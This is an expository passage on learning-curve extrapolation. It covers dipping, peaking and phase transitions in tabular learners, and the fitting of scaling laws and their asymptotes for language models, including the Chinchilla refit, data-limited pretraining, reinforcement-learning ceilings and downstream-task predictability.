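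A curve that passes these tests needn't be monotone at every measured point. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), which uses the database to test methods for choosing among learners, notes that the curves largely violate monotonicity and diminishing returns. This is compatible with the test results, because small random rises violate a strict mathematical assumption without being statistically significant.

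All the learners ran with default settings. TabNet does badly mainly on small training sets, and Yan and colleagues suspect that its defaults suit larger ones. They left the effect of tuning to future work because of the computation required, so the 74.3% rate is evidence only about TabNet with its default settings.

### What feature scaling repaired

To see whether unscaled features were to blame, Yan and colleagues tried min-max scaling, which maps each feature to a fixed range, and standardisation, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scaling helped a few learners a lot and most of them little, as the shares of ill-behaved curves on the 72 curated datasets show:

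| Learner | No scaling | Min-max | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge classifier | 20.8% | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 29.2% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 65.3% | 62.5% | 47.2% |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6% | 18.1% | 6.9% |

The overall rate was 14.9% without scaling, 13.5% with min-max scaling and 11.2% with standardisation. Part of that drop isn't due to scaling, because only the unscaled figure includes all the newer learners, such as TabNet.

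The perceptron's peaks were a software artefact. The program trains on small batches, and the last batch contains the leftover examples. With batches of 200, a training set of 401 would end with a batch of one. Such a tiny batch can disrupt training, so the error jumps at particular training-set sizes on many datasets. Standardising the features stabilises training and removes the peaks. Anyone who sees one anchor with an error far above its neighbours' could check for this before fitting a curve, and avoid it by measuring at a slightly different size.

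The ridge classifier's peaks nearly vanish with min-max scaling, but not with standardisation. One likely reason is that min-max scaling usually gives features a smaller spread, so the same penalty on large coefficients suppresses the peak more strongly, as in linear regression.

Linear discriminant analysis can't benefit from feature scaling, because if each feature is multiplied by some factor, the learner divides the corresponding weight by the same factor and its predictions stay the same apart from rounding. Its error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features, for the reason given in the section on linear regression. The true rate of peaking is probably higher than the measured one, because about 15% of the curated datasets have fewer than 16 features, so their smallest training set, with 16 examples, is already past the peak.

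### Dipping and the wrong limit

A peak is temporary, so the error still falls to its limit with enough data. With dipping, the error is lowest at a finite training-set size, and its limit is higher than that minimum. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) say that dipping requires both that the best possible rule is unavailable to the learner and that the learner optimises something other than the measure used to evaluate it. Both conditions are common in classification, because the error rate is hard to optimise directly.

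The nearest-centroid classifier is a known example of a model that can get worse with more data. It averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new case to the class with the closer average. Averaging minimizes the squared distance to the training examples, which doesn't necessarily minimize classification errors.

Suppose a single measurement has to separate two equally common classes. In class A it is normally distributed around 0 and in class B around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. But 3 in every 10,000 records of class B contain −9999, a code for a missing value that nobody has removed. With half the training examples from each class, the expected errors are:

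| Training examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 17.5% |
| 16 | 16.7% |
| 32 | 16.4% |
| 2,000 | 24.7% |
| 20,000 | 49% |
| Unlimited | 65% |

A power law with offset through the first three points levels off at 16.3%. The early curve looks ideal because only about one in 200 training sets of 32 examples contains the code. With unlimited data, the code pulls the average of class B from 2 down to −1, on the other side of class A. The classifier then assigns everything above −0.5 to class A, including nearly all ordinary members of class B.

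The 65% limit comes from this learner, not from the data. A cut-off at 1 would be wrong only 15.9% of the time. The nearest-centroid classifier could represent that cut-off but doesn't find it, because averaging gives a rare extreme value so much influence.

Loog and Viering cite an even stronger example, in which every linear classifier trained with a convex substitute for the error rate ends up with an error close to 100%. They also describe dipping in a decision-tree program that had to learn whether a row of binary features contained an odd or even number of ones.

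Before the new database, researchers had seen the nearest-centroid classifier dip only on artificial problems. In the database, it dips on 13.2% of the 265 datasets, and on 27.2% after min-max scaling. Even ensembles of decision trees, whose curves are normally among the best-behaved, dip severely on one dataset of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi. Yan and colleagues don't know what causes most of the irregularities.

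Some of these dips may be peaks that the curves are too short to show in full. The test only compares the largest available training set with smaller ones, and Yan and colleagues warn that the result could change if the curves were longer. For example, if linear discriminant analysis were trained on a dataset with 1,000 features and 900 training examples, its error would still be rising towards its peak at the last anchor. The curve would count as dipping, although the error would fall again with more data.

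### Rises without either cause

Other rises fit neither explanation. Loog and Viering describe learners that directly minimise the loss used to evaluate them, but whose expected loss still rises at some training-set sizes. With squared loss, the curve eventually recovers. For one problem with absolute loss, it goes up and down forever. The limit fitted to such a curve depends partly on where the anchors fall in the oscillation.

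Even with a correct model, expected loss can rise with more data on a particular problem. In an example from the same survey, a Bayesian learner estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads, starting with all probabilities equally likely. This prior happens to be centred on the true value, so the learner's first prediction, 1/2, is already perfect, with an expected log loss of 0.693. The first toss can only move the prediction away from the truth, to 2/3 for the side that came up, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. It peaks at 0.765 after two tosses, then slowly falls back towards 0.693.

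### Phase transitions give no warning

A phase transition, which is an abrupt improvement in performance, leads to the opposite mistake, because the early curve suggests a limit that is much too high. Theorists had long studied phase transitions, but Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier examples on real datasets. Many of TabNet's curves have one, usually at a small training-set size, and some have several. The perceptron has a few as well, but they all disappear with feature scaling. Yan and colleagues identified phase transitions by eye, so there is no overall rate of how often they occur.

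The saturating rational function can stay nearly flat and then drop sharply if its exponent is large. With a starting error of 50%, a limit of 10%, a half-saturation size of 1,000 and an exponent of 10, the error falls by only 0.04 percentage points over the first 500 examples. It then drops to 30% at 1,000 examples and 10.7% at 1,500.

Someone with data up to 500 examples would see a flat line at 50%. If single runs have a standard deviation of two points, detecting a fall of 0.04 points would take roughly 10,000 runs. Even if the measurements were perfect, two learners could have identical curves up to 500 examples, after which only one ever improves. No method that uses only those measurements can give the right limit for both.

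An early version of *LCDB 1.1* shows that the saturating rational function (mmf4 in the formula comparison) can fit a phase transition well when the measurements cover the drop. But a good fit to one drop doesn't rule out another drop, since some TabNet curves have several transitions.

### How much worse the fits become

Yan and colleagues fitted three of the leading formulas, pow4, mmf4 and wbl4, to the curves that weren't flat. For pow4, the shifted power law, they averaged the logarithm of the mean squared error, which keeps a few very bad fits from dominating. By this measure, the squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, which means the typical miss in error rate was more than three times as large. The difference between non-convex and convex curves was similar, as were the results for the other two formulas.

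This comparison covers only the measurements used in the fit, so it doesn't show how far an extrapolation would miss. In the nearest-centroid example, the curve fits the first three measurements perfectly, but the estimated limit is wrong by almost 49 points. A poor fit is therefore a useful warning that a curve is irregular, but a good fit is reassuring only about the training-set sizes it covers.

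Early measurements can also mislead someone who only wants to pick a learner. The early version of *LCDB 1.1* tested successive halving, which drops the weaker candidates as the training sets grow, on five learners whose curves often cross. When the search started at 16 examples, it failed to choose the best or second-best learner in about 80% of cases, while a random choice would fail in 60%. Starting at 59 examples improved the results.

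### Workarounds and their biases

If a peak's position is roughly known, as it is for linear discriminant analysis, one can fit only the anchors well past the peak. For most other irregularities, nobody knows in advance where the regular part of the curve begins. Some researchers instead smooth the curve before fitting it.

In *SPARC*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose experiments in materials science. They wanted to know whether more records would improve a fixed combination of three tree-based models. They used two datasets, one of 99 polymers that help produce hydrogen from water and one of 160 records on the stability of metal-oxide catalysts. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean. At each training-set size, they averaged R² over 20 random splits, then replaced each average with the highest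 one up to that point. They fitted an exponential with offset to this running maximum and used the curve's limit as the estimated performance ceiling.

For the polymers, the fitted ceiling was 0.220, with a 90% interval from 0.149 to 0.560. For the catalysts it was −0.031, with an interval from −0.089 to 0.077. Feng and colleagues concluded that ten more polymers would raise R² by about 0.008 and that more catalyst records of the same kind would hardly help.

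A running maximum never falls, so it always suits a saturating formula, but it also makes noise look like learning. Suppose the true R² is 0.20 at seven training-set sizes and each measured average has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected running maximum then climbs from 0.200 to 0.211, 0.217, 0.221, 0.223, 0.225 and 0.227. This looks like a typical learning curve levelling off, even though the true R² never changes. The bias in the materials study is probably smaller, because each split used the same test records at every size, so the errors would tend to move together. The exponential tends to flatten too early, which biases the estimated ceiling downward, but there is no reason for the two biases to cancel.

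The running maximum, or the running minimum for an error curve, is much more misleading for a dipping learner. In the nearest-centroid example, the running minimum would stay at about 16% while the actual error rose to 65%. It estimates the best performance at any training set size so far, which is a sensible target only for someone who can discard data or keep an older model.

Feng and colleagues describe their ceiling as a summary of the sizes they tested, not as a limit on what is possible. Their own results support that caution, since their full method, which used different models and a different evaluation, reached an R² of 0.704 on the polymers and 0.724 on the catalysts, far above both fitted ceilings.

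Another approach is to change the learner itself so that, with high probability, its error never rises as data are added. Loog and Viering describe a wrapper that trains a new model as data arrive but keeps the old one unless the new one does significantly better on separate validation data. The wrapped learner may improve more slowly, however, and its curve is flat whenever the wrapper keeps the old model. Someone fitting a curve to one of those flat stretches could mistake it for the learner's limit.

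Later methods avoid setting aside validation data. A 1996 textbook conjectured that no classifier could both approach the Bayes error on every problem and never get worse on average as training data grows. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* reports that researchers proved in 2022 that such classifiers exist. Their average error never rises with more data, but the curve can still have a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

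Stronger regularisation doesn't reliably prevent error from rising with more data, since Loog and Viering report experiments in which it made some rises worse. Novikov lists extrapolating a non-monotone curve from its initial segment as an open problem.

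## Language models: estimating the loss that more data cannot remove

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their usual error measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they forecast its loss by fitting curves, called scaling laws, to the results of many smaller runs. Many of these curves have an asymptote, which may differ from the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

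### One limit for model size and data

The best-known scaling law is a power law with offset in two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are positive constants to fit.

If N stays fixed while D grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, the asymptote of an ordinary learning curve for a model of that size. If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. The loss approaches E only if both N and D grow without bound.

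Earlier laws didn't always include the constant. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a sum of two power laws, one in model size and one in training steps, with no constant. The predicted loss therefore falls toward zero as both grow, which is impossible for real text because several continuations are usually plausible. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* split the loss into a reducible part and an irreducible part.

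In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the formula with E to the losses of more than 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data, and the estimate of E was a by-product. They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

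The training runs were shorter than one full pass through the training text, so nearly every batch was new to the model when the loss was computed. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use the training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula only to the final loss of each run. The step size shrinks on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. Partway through a long run, the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end at that point. Taking the losses at several values of D from one run would therefore bias the curve. They argue that this bias contributed to earlier advice to use most additional computation to train larger models.

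The fit used the Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers. This loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. A search from 4,500 starting points gave E = 1.69.

### Refitting the Chinchilla data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They recovered 245 of the runs from a published scatter plot, reading model size and computation from each point's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. They left five runs out of their main fit. The models in these runs had very little training data for their size, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar computation.

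The last three columns below compare the losses that each set of constants predicts.

| Fit | β | Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Loss at Chinchilla's size | Limit, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without the five outliers | 0.366 | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the outliers | 0.452 | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.89 |

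The standard error of E is 0.03 without the outliers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88, and 0.044 with them, which gives roughly 1.80 to 1.98. The original estimate, for which Besiroglu and colleagues list no interval, lies below both ranges.

The original authors confirmed that their solver had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their program averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss so small that the solver stopped early. The solver also stopped early when they refitted the formula to resampled data to measure its uncertainty. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the resulting intervals were far too narrow. The exponent that sets how model size should grow with computation had an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

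Separately, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this raises the data term by 13%, or about 0.04, so the printed formula fits the data badly. The rounding has almost no effect on E.

All three fits agree in the middle of the data but diverge as the models grow. The limit and the exponent β rise together, as they did in the noisy fits to image classifiers. Five of the 245 runs are enough to change E by 0.07, more than twice its standard error in the main fit.

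The limit is also far from any model in the table. On the main refitted curve, a model with one billion parameters levels off at a loss of 2.17 with unlimited data, and one with 70 billion at 1.90. For example, getting within 0.01 of E would take 3,000 times Chinchilla's parameters and 1,650 times its training tokens. The standard error of 0.03 assumes that the formula still holds at that scale, so it understates the uncertainty about the real limit.

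The practical advice from the Chinchilla study has held up better. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the refit implies about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original guidance. But this is little evidence about E, because E is the same for every combination of N and D and so drops out of the calculation of how best to divide computation between them.

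### Why E is not simply the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues justify the formula by splitting the loss into three parts: the loss of the best possible predictor, the extra loss of the best transformer with N parameters, and the extra loss from making only one pass over D tokens. They identify the first part with the "entropy of natural text", the uncertainty about the next token that no predictor could remove. E is meant to represent this entropy, but its fitted value is the constant that best matches the measured losses, given the rest of the formula.

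Even a perfect estimate would apply only to one kind of text, processed in one way. The entropy per token depends on how the software splits text into tokens and on the mix of web pages, books, news and code. It also depends on how much preceding text the model can use, because a longer context can make the next token easier to predict. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits the formula separately to the loss on general text and on each of several benchmarks, so each has its own E.

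The irreducible loss E also seems to depend on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, and reports a higher irreducible loss for them than for ordinary language models. If E depended only on the text, it would be the same for both. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since the loss reported for diffusion models is usually an upper bound.

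The loss of ordinary transformers could level off above the entropy of the text, just as the error of the nearest-neighbour rule levels off above the Bayes error. A well-estimated E is then an upper bound on that entropy.

It is also uncertain whether the formula holds far from the data used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) tests it on a collection of runs called Farseer, where it has an R² of 0.995. Its errors were about three times as large for runs far beyond the fitted range in both N and D as for runs inside the range. A rival formula roughly halved the error inside the range. Far outside it, the rival was barely more accurate in the same test, but much more accurate when the fit used a different selection of runs.

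In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws. They found that the choice of formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. They confirmed this by varying such choices on existing models and models they trained themselves. Many papers also omitted details needed to reproduce the work, so the survey includes a checklist of what to report. They don't prescribe a method, because no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

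### The best loss from a fixed amount of text

The Chinchilla experiments had more text than they needed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They cite estimates that the computation used for training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%. They fixed the training set at 200 million tokens and compared training recipes by their fitted asymptotes.

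These asymptotes are therefore limits in the size or number of models, not in the amount of data.

The standard recipe repeats the text several times and makes the model larger, with the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1. With too many repetitions or parameters, the loss began to rise again. The lowest loss was 3.75, with a model of 600 million parameters. Because the curve turns upwards, Kim and colleagues used this measured minimum instead of fitting a limit.

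For the regularised recipe, they retuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes at each of four model sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary value. The loss now fell steadily with model size, and the fitted curve was

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters.

Weight decay and the number of passes over the data had to be retuned for every model size. Larger models didn't reliably do better with the weight decay that was best for the smallest one. With the smallest model's number of passes, the loss levelled off much sooner, so a fit would have put the limit too high.

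Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of K models trained with different random starting weights and data orders. As K grew, the loss approached a limit, and the gap between them shrank roughly as 1/K. With 300-million-parameter models, the fitted limit was 3.34, lower than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43.

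The best settings for one model were not the best for a large ensemble. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay raised the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the ensemble's limiting loss from 3.34 to 3.27. If each loss approaches its limit exactly as 1/K, where K is the number of models, the two curves cross at three models.

The best recipe increases both the number of models, K, and their size. For each of the four sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against K and took its limit. They then fitted another curve through these four limits, and it levelled off at a loss of 3.17.

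| Recipe | Largest case measured | Loss there | Fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised single model | 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.47 | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, retuned | 8 models | 3.32 | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, with models of growing size | 5 models of 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.26 | 3.17 |

The figure of 3.47 comes from the fitted curve, and 3.26 is inferred from the published comparison with the standard recipe. The limits are 0.04 to 0.09 below the measured range, while the refitted Chinchilla curve at Chinchilla's own size is still 0.16 above E. The gap is smaller here because loss falls roughly as 1/N or 1/K, much faster than in the Chinchilla fits.

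Random variation also has a modest effect on the single-model limit. Repeated runs of one model had a standard deviation of about 0.008. With these four sizes and an exponent near 1, this noise gives the limit a standard deviation of about 0.02. Kim and colleagues found similar variation when they refitted the curve with three random seeds: the limit varied by at most 0.02. The gap between 3.43 and 3.34 is well above this variation.

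Other sources of error are harder to rule out. The fit estimates three constants from only four points. The largest model, which affects the limit most, also has a different shape from the rest, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model. The figure of 3.17 depends on two stages of fitting, which the seed test didn't cover. Kim and colleagues advise treating the asymptotes as rough estimates.

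A limit also applies only to the training recipe it was estimated for. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text plus text generated by an eight-model ensemble reached a loss of 3.36. This is lower than the estimated limit for an infinitely large model trained on the same original data with the regularised recipe.

### From a lower loss to a saving in data

Kim and colleagues convert these losses into amounts of data by estimating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match them. They measured its best loss at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law with an offset. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, so they describe the best recipe as 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe.

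The conversion is an interpolation, because 1.03 billion lies between two measured sizes. Only the loss of 3.17 is extrapolated. The best ensemble actually trained is 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, a figure that needs no extrapolation. The regularised single model is 2.29 times as data-efficient at the limit and 2.09 times as measured. Most of the claimed saving therefore doesn't depend on the asymptotes.

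They also suggest that the saving would persist with much more data. They repeated the procedure at all four token counts and fitted a curve in D for each recipe. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the limits between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have the same exponent α and the same limit, but different constants A1 and A2 multiplying D^(−α), the second needs (A2/A1)^(1/α) times as much data as the first to reach any given loss, so the saving would be a constant factor.

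These limits in D are much less certain than the limits in model size. According to the fitted constants, the standard recipe has a loss of about 3.0 at 1.6 billion tokens, more than 1 above its limit. Coming within 0.1 of the limit would take roughly 20,000 to 40,000 times as much text as the largest training set. Kim and colleagues note that the limits should be equal if every recipe eventually reaches the entropy of text. The fitted limits are similar, which is compatible with that, but three curves with four points each aren't enough to establish it when the measured losses are so far above the limits.

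### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the saturating rational function to this stage:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

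R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve the problem, and R0 is its starting value. C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). A is the ceiling and B is the exponent, though both symbols had different meanings in the scaling law above. C_mid is the half-saturation size, measured in computation.

The horizontal axis is therefore computation, not the number of training examples. The model trains on the same set of about 53,000 maths problems several times. The ceiling is an estimate of what this model can reach with this recipe and these problems, not of how much additional problems would help.

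Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. To fit the rest, they tried many combinations of A and C_mid and found the best B for each.

In their largest experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The later measurements followed the extrapolated curve closely, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Three repeats of a smaller run had suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so the 0.01 difference is within the expected noise.

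This test was easier than the doubling of computation suggests. With the published constants, C_mid is about 10,900 GPU-hours and B is 1.70, so the curve had covered 93% of the distance to its ceiling by 50,000 GPU-hours and would cover 98% by 100,000. Even if the pass rate had started at zero, the predicted rise over the second half would be only three percentage points, so a forecast that simply repeated the last observed value would also have come close.

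The experiment is more useful as evidence about which formula to fit. A power law with offset, fitted to measurements from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The saturating rational function gave 0.645 in both cases. Both ranges included measurements well below C_mid, where the power law has the wrong shape. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to the later part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

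The roughly 75 points in the large fit are not independent measurements. Each comes from the same model after another 100 steps, tested on the same problems, so a lucky or unlucky start can affect all the later points. A close fit shows that this run was smooth, but not that another run would have the same ceiling. The three repeated runs are better evidence of that, and their estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. The bias that Hoffmann and colleagues found in mid-run measurements matters less here, because Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

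The ceiling also changed with the recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In another, allowing longer answers raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and a much larger model reached 0.71. Some recipes became unstable. The initial baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers exceeded the length limit. A saturating curve fitted to the early part of such a run would not predict the collapse.

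### When loss falls smoothly and accuracy doesn't

Most users of language models care more about task performance than about loss on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found that their models with lower loss also scored better on average on three question-answering benchmarks, which they had not used to choose the recipes. On other tasks, accuracy can stay near zero or at chance level while the loss falls, then rise quickly.

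For example, suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten tokens in a row are right, and each token has the same probability of being right, independently of the others.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |

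Over the first three rows, the loss nearly halves but accuracy stays below 3%. As with the phase transitions in tabular data, someone who saw only those accuracies might conclude that the model would never do the task well. Here, though, the falling loss shows that the model is improving, so a less strict score, such as the average probability of the correct tokens, would show it too.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common irregular curves are. They went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to test models of different sizes. In the regular case, performance follows

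y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where x is the model's loss on a validation text. Plotted against exp(c·x), this is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where performance got worse as the loss fell, tasks where it changed direction, tasks where it was very noisy, tasks where it had no clear trend, and "breakthrough" tasks, where it followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

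The 39% applies to one set of models and tasks, and the same task can behave differently in another experiment. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in the 2024 data but improved smoothly in a later study with different models and a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the 2024 models showed a trend, but the later study's models did not because they covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers measure the curve, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may reduce it.

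Even the choice of validation text can change the result. One comparison plotted scores on a conversational question-answering task against validation loss, for models trained on two collections of web text. One collection looked better when the loss was measured on web text, and the other looked better when it was measured on computer code. The task scores were the same in both cases, and only the losses changed.

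*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) discusses the 39% figure and agrees that task performance is often unpredictable. It reports that well-chosen scores can remove some but not all of the irregularity. To avoid the problem, it describes predicting performance from the training loss instead of from the amount of data or computation. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design.

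That helps with comparing models at a loss that some model has already reached. It helps less with extrapolation, because Lourie and colleagues found that most of the tasks were irregular in plots of performance against loss. Two models with the same loss may be equally good at a task, but that doesn't show how good a model with a lower loss will be. So even an exact value of E would not give the limit of accuracy on a task unless the relationship between loss and accuracy were known all the way down to E.
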